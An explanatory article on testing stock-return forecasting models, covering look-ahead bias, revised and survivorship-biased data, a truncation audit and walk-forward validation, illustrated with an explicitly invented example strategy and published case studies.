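# Evaluating return-forecasting models: walk-forward validation, look-ahead bias and transaction costs

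## What a return forecast is and why small errors in testing matter

A return is the percentage change in the value of an investment over a period, counting any dividends or interest. A stock that rises from $100 to $101 in a month and pays a 50-cent dividend has returned 1.5%. Researchers mostly work with the excess return, which is the return minus what the same money would have earned in cash, usually in short-term government bills. They subtract the cash return because investors can earn it without a model. A return-forecasting model uses information investors can observe today, such as past prices, company accounts, interest rates and news, to estimate a future excess return. These models range from regressions on a single predictor to neural networks and large language models.

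Learning whether a new model works by waiting for new returns could take decades, so researchers use backtests, which simulate what a forecasting model or trading rule would have earned on past data. Backtests are quick to run but easy to get wrong. Even a tiny error can ruin one, because the predictable part of returns is also tiny. A mistake too small to notice in most kinds of forecasting can account for all of the apparent profit in a backtest.

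### From forecast to profit

Market-timing models forecast one market over time, for example by predicting whether US stocks as a whole will beat cash next month. Ranking models compare many stocks on one date, for example by predicting which of 500 will do best over the next month, whatever the market does. A ranking model makes hundreds of bets per period instead of one, but stocks move together, so 500 stocks amount to far fewer than 500 independent bets.

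Investors usually trade on a ranking through a long-short portfolio, which buys the stocks with the highest forecasts and sells short those with the lowest. Selling short means borrowing shares, selling them, and buying them back later, at a profit if the price has dropped. With equal sums on the two sides, market-wide rises and falls roughly cancel out, and the portfolio earns the difference between the returns of the stocks it holds and those it has shorted.

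Jacquier, Muhle-Karbe and Mulligan (2025), in *In-Sample and Out-of-Sample Sharpe Ratios for Linear Predictive Models*, write out the path from data to profit in its simplest form. For a single asset it runs:

- return: r(t+1) = β·s(t) + ε(t+1), where s(t) is a signal known on day t, β is its true effect and ε is noise;
- forecast: β·s(t);
- position: the forecast divided by the variance of the noise, so that riskier assets get less money;
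- profit: the position chosen on day t times the return on day t+1.

The dates in brackets matter most because the position on day t may depend only on that day's information set, which is everything a forecaster could have known when making the forecast. Using any later information inflates the result, an error called look-ahead bias.

The standard measure of the outcome is the Sharpe ratio, the mean excess return divided by its standard deviation, which analysts normally quote per year. If returns on different days are independent, the mean grows in proportion to time and the standard deviation in proportion to its square root. A daily ratio can then be converted to an annual one by multiplying it by √252, about 15.9, because there are 252 trading days in a year. This conversion can be inaccurate when returns are correlated. Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, found that correlation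 between one month's return and the next could cause a hedge fund's annual ratio to be overstated by as much as 65%.

In practice nobody knows β, so the researcher has to estimate it. Performance on the data used for the estimate is called in-sample, and performance on data that played no part in the fitting is called out-of-sample. Jacquier and colleagues show why the two differ. The estimate contains some of the noise of the fitting period. When the researcher tests the model on that same period, the profit includes the product of the noise in the estimate and the same noise in the returns, which is positive on average. On later data the noise in the returns is new, so the product averages zero. In-sample profit therefore includes a component that no investor could have collected. In a simulation of commodity futures with many parameters, Jacquier and colleagues found that a strategy fitted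 on ten years of data kept, on average, only 30% of its in-sample Sharpe ratio, compared with the 50% given by a common rule of thumb.

### Why returns are hard to predict

Average returns are small compared with their fluctuations, so only more years of data can make estimates of the average much more precise. Noguer i Alonso (2026), in *Markets Are Not Random, They Are Hard to Predict*, calculates the error in an estimated mean return as about σ/√T, where σ is annual volatility (the standard deviation of returns) and T is the number of years of data. Recording prices every minute instead of every month improves the estimate of volatility but does almost nothing to improve the estimate of the mean. A researcher needs roughly (2.8/θ)² years of data to have an 80% chance of detecting a strategy with annual Sharpe ratio θ at the usual 5% significance level. For a ratio of 0.33, that is about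 72 years.

Long histories also cause problems because market conditions change. Lommers, El Harzli and Kim (2021) point out in *Confronting Machine Learning With Financial Research* that most learning algorithms assume all the data come from one fixed distribution, which is not true of markets, and that a financial variable usually has only one limited history. The designer of an image classifier can collect more photographs, but a forecaster cannot collect a second sample of a year such as 2008.

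Competition also weakens predictable patterns. When traders find that a certain kind of stock tends to rise, they buy it earlier, the price goes up before the forecast period starts, and the pattern shrinks. It need not vanish. As Noguer i Alonso explains, following a 1980 argument by the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz, if prices already reflected all information, nobody would pay to gather it, and then prices could not reflect it. Some predictability survives as payment for research or for bearing risk. Predictability also depends on what information the forecaster has. A price can be unforecastable from public daily data but quite forecastable for a dealer who sees the incoming orders.

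Published evidence fits this account. *What Useful Alphas?* (2026) covers long-short portfolios built on published anomalies, patterns in stock returns that standard theories of risk do not explain. The median anomaly earned about 48 basis points (bp, hundredths of a percentage point) a month across all stocks through 2005, but only about 7 bp among large stocks after 2005. Both the period and company size differ, so the whole drop cannot be attributed to competition, but an earlier study by David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff put the decline after publication alone at roughly half. In Chinese stocks, *AlphaAgent* (2025) tracked three older kinds of signal whose correlations with later returns began between 0.022 and 0.036 and fell to near zero within five years. Signals proposed by the paper's own system, which uses a language model, held at about 0.02.

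*Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025), however, shows that models fitted to finite samples cannot fully recover a true signal, so their measured accuracy understates how predictable returns are. *Autonomous Market Intelligence* (2026) also reports statistically significant daily profits, after adjustment for risk, from an AI agent in 2025–2026, in a market where daily anomaly profits had nearly disappeared since the early 2000s. That record covers at most about a year, and over one year only a risk-adjusted ratio of about 2 or more is statistically significant. The effect is therefore either very large or partly luck, and a longer record is needed to tell which.

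### How a small correlation becomes a large Sharpe ratio

Suppose a trader takes a position each day in proportion to a standardised forecast, one rescaled to have mean zero and standard deviation one. Call the forecast x and the next day's return, rescaled the same way, y. Let ρ be the correlation between them. The day's profit is x times y, and its mean is ρ, by the definition of correlation. If x and y are jointly normal, the mean of x²y² is 1 + 2ρ², so the variance of the profit is 1 + 2ρ² − ρ², or 1 + ρ². Firoozye and Koshiyama (2019), in *Optimal Dynamic Strategies on Gaussian Returns*, thus obtain

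daily Sharpe ratio = ρ / √(1 + ρ²).

For the correlations found in finance, the denominator is practically 1, so the daily Sharpe ratio is about ρ and the annual one is about ρ√252.

| Correlation ρ | Share of daily variance predicted (ρ²) | Annual Sharpe ratio | Years needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.04% | 0.32 | 78 |
| 0.03 | 0.09% | 0.48 | 35 |
| 0.05 | 0.25% | 0.79 | 12 |
| 0.10 | 1.00% | 1.58 | 3 |

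A daily return forecast that has a correlation of 0.05 with actual returns is enough for a respectable trading strategy before costs, though it would be worthless by the standards of almost any other prediction task. It leaves 99.75% of the daily variance unexplained and gets the direction right on 51.6% of days. Its out-of-sample R² (the share by which it cuts squared errors below those of a benchmark forecast) would be a fraction of one percent.

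By the same arithmetic, a forecast with no skill shows an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.32 if just enough future information leaks into it to give it a correlation of 0.02 with returns. It picks the right direction on 50.6% of days, which nobody would notice by looking. If a model has a true correlation of 0.03 and a leak raises the measured figure to 0.05, its Sharpe ratio rises from 0.48 to 0.79. *Post Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios* (2026) puts the highest Sharpe ratio one should expect of a real strategy at around 0.16 a day, or 2.5 a year. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.16, so an error of 0.02 covers an eighth of the range between no skill and the best believable skill.

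Ranking many stocks makes this worse. Splitting capital equally among N independent bets of equal risk and quality doesn't change the mean return, but it divides the standard deviation by √N and so multiplies the Sharpe ratio by √N. Ten such bets with no skill, each with a leak worth 0.02, show a Sharpe ratio of 1.0.

Significance tests do not protect against leaks of future data. The t-statistic of a strategy's average return is its annual Sharpe ratio times the square root of the number of years, so a leak that persists through the sample looks more convincing the longer the backtest runs. *Sharpe Ratio Inference after Machine Learning* (2026) shows that even without a leak, conventional confidence intervals can fail when the return signal is itself an estimate.

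### A leak in a published study

In 2023 the economists Leland Farmer, Lawrence Schmidt and Allan Timmermann argued in the *Journal of Finance* that the US stock market is mostly unpredictable but has "pockets", periods when simple predictors such as the dividend-price ratio work. They also argued that an investor could recognise a pocket while it was happening. Their method first forecast the market's return from past data, then used the accuracy of those forecasts around a given date to decide whether the market was in a pocket.

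Cakici, Fieberg and colleagues (2024), in *Pockets of Predictability*, reran the code and found that it averaged over dates before and after each day, although the paper had described an average over earlier dates only. They concluded that correcting this invalidated most of the study's findings. Farmer, Schmidt and Timmermann (2024), in *Comment on Cakici, Fieberg, Neumaier, Poddig, and Zaremba*, acknowledged the error and traced it to a function left over from an earlier version of the analysis, which someone had compiled under a name suggesting that it used only past data. The error let future data into the rule for deciding when to rely on the return forecasts, but not into the forecasts themselves. When the rule used only past data, the evidence for predictability became much weaker and often disappeared.

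In their reply, Farmer and colleagues also repaired the method by shrinking each forecast towards zero and ignoring pockets shorter than 21 trading days, which restored their main conclusions. This support is weaker because they devised the repair after seeing the corrected method fail on the same data. Cakici, Fieberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil in the Details*, then varied nine design choices to produce 19,440 versions of the repaired method. Most did not forecast significantly better, at the 5% level, than the market's historical average return. For one strategy, restoring a time trend that the repair had dropped cut the annual alpha (the return beyond what exposure to the market explains) from 4.51% to 1.65%. Pockets may still exist, but no investor could have traded as the original backtest assumes.

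### The example strategy

The running example is an invented strategy with invented results. Its model covers 500 large US stocks, with data from 2000 to 2025. The model's label, the outcome it is trained to predict, is each stock's return over the next 20 trading days. Once a week the strategy re-ranks the stocks and adjusts a long-short portfolio, which holds $1 of purchases and $1 of short sales for every $1 of capital. In the backtest, the strategy returns 12% a year gross, meaning before trading costs, with 10% volatility. The 12% excludes interest on the capital, so it is already an excess return, and the gross Sharpe ratio is 1.2.

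On an average day this portfolio gains about 0.05%, while its typical daily swing is 0.63%, about 13 times as much. At 10% volatility, a leak worth a Sharpe ratio of 0.32 would account for 3.2 of the 12 percentage points of annual return. By comparison, the median anomaly among large stocks after 2005 earned 7 bp a month, or less than 1% a year, though the comparison is rough because those portfolios carry different amounts of risk.

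A ratio of 1.2 is high for large stocks, though not out of line with published backtests. *Machine learning from a "Universe" of signals* (Li, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) compares its results with those of a well-known 2020 study by Shihao Gu, Bryan Kelly and Dacheng Xiu, which used predictors from published research. With boosted regression trees (a method that adds up many small decision trees) and portfolios weighted by company size, the earlier study reported a Sharpe ratio of 0.81. Li and colleagues instead gave their model more than 18,000 signals built mechanically from company accounts, with no selection in hindsight, and got 0.30. Their code matched the earlier study's performance when they used published predictors, so the code does not explain the gap. The gap may come partly from real expertise in designing predictors and partly from knowing which ones had worked.

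The example's 12% could be partly due to the use of future data, label leakage, a model pretrained on data from the test period, a weak benchmark, picking the best of many attempts, or the omission of trading costs.

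## Using only data that existed on the forecast date

A number in a financial database has up to three dates: the period it describes, the day its source published it, and the day its source revised it. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics published an unemployment rate of 5.3% for January 1990 on 2 February 1990, then changed it to 5.4% on 8 March 1996, according to FRED, the economic database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Many data files keep only the period and the latest value, so a backtest that reads such a file will use 5.4% for a forecast dated 31 January 1990. A forecaster working that day had no figure for January, and one working between the publication and the revision had 5.3%.

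A forecast may use only data that was public on the forecast date, in the form it had then. In *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning*, Nikolopoulos (2026) shows that a trading rule restricted in this way has an expected profit of zero if returns are unpredictable. Let F(t−1) be the public information at the end of the previous period. If returns are unpredictable, the expected excess return given F(t−1) is zero. When the position x(t) depends only on F(t−1), the expected profit is therefore x(t) times zero, however elaborate the rule. If x(t) depends on anything outside F(t−1), this argument fails and a rule with no skill can show a profit. Nikolopoulos considers crude violations rare in mature research but subtle ones widespread.

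### Company accounts before their filing date

Companies publish their accounts weeks after closing them. The largest US companies have 60 days from the end of the fiscal year to file an annual report, medium-sized ones have 75 and the rest have 90. For fiscal years that ended on 31 December 2024, the deadlines were 3, 17 and 31 March, with weekend deadlines moved to Monday (Winston & Strawn, 2024). Quarterly reports are due after 40 or 45 days. A company can get 15 more days for an annual report, or five for a quarterly one, by filing a notice that it will be late (Troutman, 2025).

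A backtest that dates accounts by the end of the fiscal year can give its model data two months before companies publish it. Share prices often jump when companies announce their profits, so the strategy appears to buy the companies with good results just before the announcement. In the example strategy, a forecast made in late January covers the next 20 trading days, when many large companies report.

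Researchers who lack filing dates often assume a fixed delay, but filing deadlines have changed. *Revisions to Accelerated Filer Definition and Accelerated Deadlines for Filing Periodic Reports*, a rule of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), cut the deadline for the largest companies from 75 days to 60, starting with fiscal years ending on or after 15 December 2006. A researcher who applies a 60-day delay to all of 2000 to 2025 could give the model some reports from the first years at least 15 days early. The delay may have to change again, because in May 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed letting companies report twice a year instead of quarterly. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) still described this as a proposal in late November.

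Actual filing dates are better than an assumed delay, but the time of day matters too. The SEC's filing system accepts documents until 10 p.m. and, as Troutman explains, gives those submitted after 5:30 p.m. the next business day's date. US stock exchanges normally close at 4 p.m., so a report filed at 5 p.m. carries that day's date even though trading ended an hour earlier. A backtest that trades on the report at that day's close is using future information. Delaying the trade until the next trading day avoids this.

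Filing dates can also be too strict, because many companies announce their main profit figures in a press release before they file the full report. A backtest based on filing dates then leaves out information that investors already had. This usually makes the strategy look worse than it was, which is a safer error than making it look better. A researcher can avoid the error by recording a separate publication date for each item.

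### Economic statistics and their revisions

Publication delays are fairly easy to fix once the researcher knows the dates. Revisions cause more trouble because the new value usually replaces the old one in the file. The FRED Blog's *ALFRED at 15* (2021) gives two examples from the monthly change in US employment:

| Month described | First release | Second release | Value as of 5 March 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
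| January 2008 | −17,000 | −22,000 | +11,000 |
| March 2020 | −701,000 | −870,000 | −1,683,000 |

The January 2008 jobs figure stayed negative until February 2011. A model that uses today's file is therefore given a small gain in jobs for that month, although the data available to investors at the time showed a loss.

The best-known test of how revisions affect forecasts uses the US composite leading index, which combines series such as building permits, new orders and stock prices that tend to turn before the wider economy. In *Turning point prediction with the composite leading index*, Diebold and Rudebusch (1991) explain that statisticians change the index's past values by filling in more complete data for the components, updating the weights, and adding or dropping components to improve the index's record of leading the economy. The last two changes use hindsight directly, since statisticians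 choose them after seeing which series gave good warnings. To recover what forecasters had seen, Diebold and Rudebusch assembled every preliminary, revised and final value since the index began in 1968, more than 70,000 entries.

*Forecasting Output with the Composite Leading Index* (1991) used real-time data to forecast economic activity. According to Heij, van Dijk and Groenen's *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Real-Time Data* (2009), the index substantially improved forecasts of industrial production when revised data were used. With the data available at the time, the benefit disappeared, and a simple model that used only past production often did best.

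Later researchers disagreed about the cause of the result and how general it was. Diebold and Rudebusch suspected the changes in the index's components. McGuckin and Ozyildirim (2003), in *Real-Time Tests of the Leading Economic Index*, replied that most of these changes were made because better data became available, old series were discontinued or new research appeared, with no formal attempt to fit the past. They found that the index did improve real-time forecasts of a broader measure of current activity, even when its components changed over time. Both worked for the Conference Board, which publishes the index, and they conceded that they could not rule out that the components had been chosen with hindsight. For instance, the components adopted in 1996 had removed two false recession signals from the historical record.

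Heij and colleagues then tested both targets on data from 1989 to 2009 and got the opposite results. The index cut the mean squared error of real-time forecasts of industrial production by 10–15%, but did not improve forecasts of the broader measure. They also found that most of the models in a 2007 Conference Board study used index values from after the forecast date. Diebold and Rudebusch had used final figures for past industrial production. This gave the simple model better data than any forecaster had, which may have made the index look less useful. So the index's usefulness depends on the period and the target. The effect of revisions is clearer, because every method Heij and colleagues tried did considerably better on revised data.

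### A strategy that escaped the 2020 crash only in revised data

In *A subscriber caught our backtest using data from the future* (2026), BestFolio, a company that publishes rule-based investment strategies, described an error in one of its backtests. The strategy moved between riskier and safer assets according to the OECD's leading indicators for 17 countries. A subscriber rebuilt the backtest and matched the published results almost exactly, but the strategy's performance collapsed when the subscriber replaced the OECD's current figures with the ones it had first published.

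The backtest used revised figures, although it never used a month's figure before the OECD had published one. After each release, the OECD refits its estimate of the long-run trend to all the data and reissues the whole history, so a fall in activity in March and April can change the indicator's value for February. These revisions move turning points closer to where they should be in hindsight, so the backtest traded on better values than were available at the time.

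BestFolio ran the strategy twice on data from 2018 onwards, with the same rules and costs:

| Measure | Revised data | Data as first published |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpe ratio | 1.19 | 0.82 |
| Worst drawdown (largest fall from a previous peak) | 11% | 34% |

In 19% of months, the two versions gave different signals about whether to take risk. The strategy avoided the crash of early 2020 with revised data but stayed invested throughout it with the original data. In 2022 it made the same move to protect itself from falling bond prices in both versions, so that success did not depend on revised data.

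BestFolio was reporting its own error and ran the tests itself. The comparison is well designed, since only the data changed, but it covers only about eight years. The versions differed in roughly 18 months, and much of the difference in drawdown comes from a single crash. Another publisher, AllocateSmartly, had tested a related strategy on original data and found that it still worked, though less well than its author had reported. That supports the direction of BestFolio's result but not its exact size. BestFolio's signals to subscribers had always used first releases, because the revisions did not exist yet, so subscribers were following a weaker strategy than the one in the published backtest.

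### Archives of past data

BestFolio could run this comparison because ALFRED, the archival version of FRED, keeps earlier versions of each series as well as the latest values that FRED shows. Economists call each dated version a vintage. The vintages form a triangle in a table with a row for each month of data and a column for each publication date, because recent months have appeared in fewer releases.

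To retrieve FRED data as it stood on 1 June 2015, a researcher sets both the start and the end of the "real-time period" to that date. Both default to today, according to FRED's *Real-Time Periods*, so a program that omits them downloads revised data for the whole backtest and gives no error message.

The FRED Blog notes that ALFRED usually starts collecting vintages of a series only when FRED adds it, though it has earlier vintages for some series. ALFRED's snapshots of the OECD indicators start in mid-2018. BestFolio states that no public archive covers the years before, so it left its older results uncorrected and added a warning.

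*Data Revisions and Real-Time Forecasting* (Clements and Galvão, 2018) points out that even in a correct vintage, the latest values are first releases or close to it, while values from ten years earlier have usually been revised many times. A model trained on that vintage learns mostly from heavily revised figures and then forecasts from a newer, less accurate one. This can weaken the forecasts, though it isn't look-ahead bias, since the whole vintage was public on the forecast date. A researcher can instead train on the first release for each month, so that the training inputs resemble the ones the model will receive in use.

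### Companies that later failed

Look-ahead bias can also come from the list of companies. In November 2001, Nvidia replaced Enron in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, just before Enron went bankrupt. A backtest from 2000 that uses today's members includes Nvidia almost two years before it joined the index and leaves out Enron. To avoid this survivorship bias, a researcher needs the list of members for each past date.

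Mutual funds give an idea of the size of survivorship bias. Carhart (1997), in *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, compared surviving funds with a sample that included the dead ones. Leaving out the dead funds raised the average return by 0.43% a year in five-year samples and by about 1% a year in samples longer than fifteen years. The bias grew with sample length because most of the funds that disappeared had done badly for several years, and a longer sample leaves out more of those years. Individual stocks behave differently from funds, so these figures are only a rough guide to a 26-year stock backtest.

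Survivorship bias raises average returns on both sides of a long-short portfolio, and these increases partly cancel out. The bias in the portfolio's return depends more on which stocks the model selects. For example, a company that lost half its value in 2009 and is still in the index today probably recovered, and the companies that didn't recover are missing from the data. A rule that buys stocks after large falls will therefore look profitable even if past falls don't predict future returns.

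Some databases include failed companies but omit their final losses. When an exchange delists a stock (removes it from trading), shareholders may be able to sell only at a much lower price in a less regulated market. The Center for Research in Security Prices (CRSP) maintains the standard database of US stock returns. Shumway (1997), in *The Delisting Bias in CRSP Data*, found that it lacked correct delisting returns for most stocks delisted since 1962 for bankruptcy and other negative reasons. Using prices from the over-the-counter market, where such shares still traded, Shumway found that the missing losses were large. These delistings were generally surprises, so a backtest can't assume that investors would have sold in time.

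Shumway and Warther (1999), in *The Delisting Bias in CRSP's Nasdaq Data*, estimated that −55% should replace the missing delisting returns of Nasdaq stocks removed for poor performance. An investor holding such a stock, last quoted at $2, would be left with 90 cents, but data that end at the $2 quote omit this loss. After making the correction, Shumway and Warther found no evidence that small Nasdaq companies had ever earned higher returns than large ones, as earlier research had reported.

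Beaver, McNichols and Price (2007) found in *Delisting returns and their effect on accounting-based market anomalies* that correcting for missing delisting returns can also raise a strategy's return. Delisted companies are especially common among those with the lowest earnings, cash flow and book value relative to price. Strategies based on these measures sell such stocks short, so their measured returns rise when the missing losses are included. Delisted companies are also common among those with the lowest accruals (the part of profit not yet received in cash). A strategy based on accruals buys these companies, so its return fell when the losses were included.

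Missing delisting returns probably matter less in the example strategy, because most failing companies shrink out of the largest 500 before an exchange delists them. But if a portfolio splits its purchases equally among 50 stocks, a single missing return of −30% would still leave a loss of 0.6% of its capital out of the backtest.

### Corrections to vendor data

Historical stock returns can be revised, as economic data are. Most recorded trade prices stay the same, but vendors change the returns they calculate from them. In *Rewriting CRSP's History*, Schwarz, Walter and Weiss (2026) compared the older version of the CRSP database, which stopped receiving updates in January 2025, with its replacement. The new version changed 9.62% of monthly stock returns by more than one basis point, and the average change among those returns was 22 basis points. Nearly all the differences arose because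 the old version assumed dividends were reinvested at the end of the month, while the new one assumes they are reinvested on the day the shares start trading without the dividend.

These changes mostly cancelled out over time. Schwarz and colleagues built long-short portfolios from 68 characteristics in thousands of ways. On average, 11.43% of a portfolio's monthly returns differed by more than 10 bp between the two versions, but its average monthly return changed by only 0.34 bp. About one result in 200 gained or lost statistical significance. The change in dividend treatment therefore adds noise to a backtest but little bias. Someone who repeats the test later may not get the same monthly figures, but saving a dated copy of the data lets them reproduce the originals. The new version still does not fill in missing delisting returns with −30%, a common correction based on Shumway's work,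 so researchers have to do this themselves.

Other vendor changes are more dangerous. Schwarz and colleagues list earlier studies that found rewritten histories in databases of analysts' forecasts, hedge fund returns, executive pay and companies' environmental and social ratings. Stock splits can cause a similar problem. If a share traded at $40 in 2005 and the company later split each share into ten, a file that adjusts old prices for splits shows $4 for 2005. Companies usually split their shares after a long rise, so a low adjusted price is a sign that the stock later did well. A model that uses the price level as an input can learn this, and a rule that excludes stocks below $5 would drop the company from the 2005 data because of a split that happened years later.

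### Trading at the price that produced the signal

Many backtests calculate a signal from the closing price and assume a trade at that same price. But the closing price is known only after the closing auction ends, and exchanges stop accepting most orders for that auction some minutes earlier.

Part of the false profit comes from the gap between the bid, the price at which an investor can sell immediately, and the ask, the price at which an investor can buy immediately. Suppose a stock's bid stays at $99.95 and its ask at $100.05. If the last trade of the day was a sale, the recorded close is $99.95. The next close is equally likely to be either price, so it averages $100.00. A backtest that buys at $99.95 after small falls records an average gain of 5 cents, or 5 bp, though the stock's value has not changed. A real buyer would have paid $100.05 and lost an average of 5 cents against the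 same next close.

This bounce is predictable, but nobody can profit from it, so it is useful for testing a research process. Nikolopoulos proposes running the whole process on simulated prices that contain the bounce but are otherwise unpredictable. Any profitable strategy the process finds in those prices is exploiting the way prices are recorded.

The simplest correction is to calculate the signal after one close and trade at the next day's open or close. Someone who trades in the closing auction can calculate the signal from prices at, say, 3:40 p.m. The 20-day outcome should start from the assumed trade price, since otherwise the model trains on a return the strategy can't earn.

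### The truncation audit

A researcher can find many of these errors automatically by deleting the future and checking whether the forecasts change. Let D be the full data set and D(t) the part of it that was public at time t. The forecast for t should be the same whether the program receives D or D(t). The audit runs as follows:

1. Run the whole program on D, and save every input and forecast.
2. Choose a set of test times. Include some at random and some around month-ends, reporting seasons and crises.
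3. For each time t, delete every record published after t. Use the publication time, down to the minute if trades take place on the same day.
4. Run the program again from the raw files, including the steps that fill in missing values, rescale the inputs and train the model. Keep the same random seed (the number that fixes the program's random choices).
5. Compare the inputs and forecasts for t with the saved ones. Any difference larger than rounding error is a leak.
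6. Find the first calculation at which the two runs differ, correct it and repeat the audit.

Retraining a large model for hundreds of dates may take too much computation. In that case, the researcher can check the inputs on many dates and the forecasts on a few. The audit would have caught the error in the "pockets of predictability" study, whose averages included later dates, because deleting the later data would have changed those averages. It also catches scaling fitted on the full sample.

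Choosing the wrong date in step 3 can make the audit useless. If the researcher deletes records by fiscal year-end instead of filing date, accounts for the year ending December 2010 remain available on 15 January 2011, even if the company had not yet filed them. Both runs use these accounts, so the forecasts match and the audit does not detect the leak.

The audit also can't detect hindsight that is already in the files. BestFolio's strategy would have passed, since its backtest respected release dates and both runs would have used the same revised values. Enron would be missing from both runs, as would any delisting losses that the vendor never recorded. Deleting data also doesn't remove later outcomes that a language model has memorised.

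Checking for these problems requires a comparison with different data. For revisions, the researcher can repeat the backtest with archived vintages, as BestFolio did. For survivorship, the researcher can quickly check by counting how many companies in the file for 2005 later disappeared. If nearly all still trade today, the file almost certainly leaves out companies that failed or merged.

Suppose the example strategy uses company accounts and its backtest had three of these faults. It dated accounts by fiscal quarter, used today's 500 largest companies for every year, and assumed trades at the same close that produced the signal. In this invented case, dating accounts by filing time cuts the annual gross return from 12% to 11%. Using the companies that were largest at the time, and including delisting losses, lowers it to 10.4%, and trading one day later lowers it to 10%. Volatility stays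 at 10%, so the Sharpe ratio falls from 1.2 to 1.0.

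## Walk-forward testing step by step

A backtest with correctly dated inputs still misleads if the model was trained on the same years it is tested on, because part of the profit then comes from noise the model has already fitted. A walk-forward test avoids this by training the model on past data, testing it on the period that follows, then moving forward in time and repeating. Every forecast in the final record therefore comes from a model fitted only to earlier data, as it would in real use.

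### The procedure

Most models have settings that training does not determine, such as the number of decision trees or the strength of a penalty that keeps a regression's coefficients small. The researcher therefore needs a training window to fit the model, a validation window to choose its settings and a test window to measure its performance.

1. Fix the length of each window and how often to refit, before looking at any results.
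2. Fit all preprocessing on the training window. Calculate every mean, scale, fill-in value and list of selected inputs from the training rows alone, then apply them unchanged to later rows.
3. Train one model per candidate setting on the training window, and keep the setting with the smallest forecast error on the validation window.
4. With that setting, repeat the preprocessing and training on both windows together, so that the model learns from the latest data.
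5. Forecast the test window once. The model stays fixed, but its inputs keep arriving, so a forecast in June 2010 uses whatever was public in June 2010.
6. Move the windows forward by the length of the test window and return to step 2.
7. Join the test forecasts in date order and calculate the strategy's returns from that single record.

The example strategy starts with eight years of training data and two of validation data, and moves forward a year at a time:

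| Fit | Training | Validation | Test | Training with a rolling window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2000–2007 | 2008–2009 | 2010 | 2000–2007 |
| 2 | 2000–2008 | 2009–2010 | 2011 | 2001–2008 |
| 3 | 2000–2009 | 2010–2011 | 2012 | 2002–2009 |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| 16 | 2000–2022 | 2023–2024 | 2025 | 2015–2022 |

This gives 16 final fits and 16 test years. With 20 candidate settings, step 3 adds 320 training runs. 2010 is a test year for the first fit, a validation year for the next two and a training year after that. Reusing the year this way is not a leak, because the 2010 returns are already known when a model forecasts 2011. A small gap is needed between periods, since a 20-day label from late December runs into January; the next section covers this.

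If the example's backtest already followed this layout, its 10% gross return and Sharpe ratio of 1.0 still hold, but only for 2010–2025. The t-statistic for those 16 years is 1.0 × √16, or 4.0, compared with 5.1 for a full 26-year test with the same Sharpe ratio.

### Why tuning needs its own window

*Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning* (2018), the working-paper version of the 2020 study of US stocks mentioned earlier, shows how much the settings matter. Gu, Kelly and Xiu fitted an ordinary regression with 920 predictors of monthly stock returns. Its out-of-sample R² was −3.46%, much worse than forecasting zero for every stock. A linear model with a penalty tuned on validation data reached 0.11%. The best setting also changed over time. The penalised model typically kept fewer than five predictors in the first ten years of testing, and between 20 and 40 after 2000. A researcher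 who looked at the whole period and then allowed 30 predictors in every year would have given the 1990 model a setting that only later data supported.

Validation results are too optimistic to report as the model's performance, because the researcher picked the setting that did best on the validation data. Gu and colleagues make this point and evaluate their models only on the test years.

Nested tuning means repeating the search for model settings at every step, using only the data available by then. *LSTM-ARIMA as a Hybrid Approach in Algorithmic Investment Strategies* (Kashif and Ślepaczuk, 2024) does this for three stock indices. Each step runs a new random search over settings and uses 1,000 trading days for training, 250 for validation and 250 for testing.

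Step 4 is optional. Gu and colleagues left it out and estimated their models on the training window alone, so their forecasts for 1987 used coefficients estimated from data ending in 1974. Refitting on both windows would have added the more recent validation data. But the chosen setting may not suit the larger sample, and some methods need the validation data for another purpose, as with neural networks, where training often stops when the validation error stops falling.

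### Where the method came from

Robert Pardo presented walk-forward analysis to traders in the 1992 book *Design, Testing and Optimization of Trading Systems* and expanded it in a second book in 2008. In Pardo's version, a trader optimises a rule's parameters on one stretch of data, trades the next stretch with those parameters, then re-optimises and repeats. The rule therefore has to succeed in many periods rather than in one lucky backtest.

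Economists were already doing something similar in 1983, when Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff tested exchange-rate models by re-estimating them on a moving window of 93 observations. They found that none beat a forecast of no change. Forecasters call this method rolling-origin evaluation, because the origin is the date from which a forecast is made. Tashman (2000) reviewed the practice and concluded that tests on a single series are more efficient and reliable when the origin moves, the researcher re-estimates the coefficients each time, and the test covers several periods. Few forecasting programs could do this properly at the time.

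Gu and colleagues used a yearly version of walk-forward testing in a large study of individual stocks. They trained on 1957–1974, validated on 1975–1986 and tested on 1987–2016. Each year they added a year to the training window and moved the 12-year validation window forward. They refitted only once a year to save computation and because most of their signals changed only annually. The example strategy has the same structure with shorter windows. So does *Interpretable Deep Learning for Stock Returns* (2025), which uses a growing training window, two years of validation and one year of testing.

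### Expanding and rolling windows

An expanding window keeps all the data since the start, so the example's training window grows from 8 years to 23. A rolling window has a fixed length and drops the oldest year whenever it adds a new one. The expanding window gives the model more data, which helps because returns are noisy. The rolling window lets it adapt faster if the market has changed.

The better choice depends on the model, according to Capponi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction*. They split the limit on a model's forecast error into three parts:

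- misspecification, because the model is too simple to describe the true pattern;
- estimation error, because the training sample is finite;
- drift, because conditions in the training window differ from those on the forecast date.

A more complex model reduces misspecification but increases estimation error. More training data reduces estimation error, but with daily or monthly returns, getting more data means going further into the past, which increases drift. A simple model on a short window can therefore beat a complex model on a long one when the market is changing quickly, so the researcher should choose the model and window together.

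Capponi and colleagues built a procedure that chooses a training window at each date, using only past data, and tested it on 17 US industry portfolios from 1990 to 2016. It achieved an out-of-sample R² of 4.9%, a relative gain of 14% over the best fixed window, and raised the monthly Sharpe ratio from 0.30 to 0.33. This is a fairly demanding comparison, because nobody could have known in 1990 which fixed window would do best. The evidence that adapting helps most in recessions is weaker. In the 1990 recession, the procedure's R² was 2.7%, against 0.9% for the shortest fixed window and negative values for the medium and long ones. But in the 2001 and 2008 recessions, the best long window nearly matched it (11.7% against 12.5%, and 3.9% against 4.1%).

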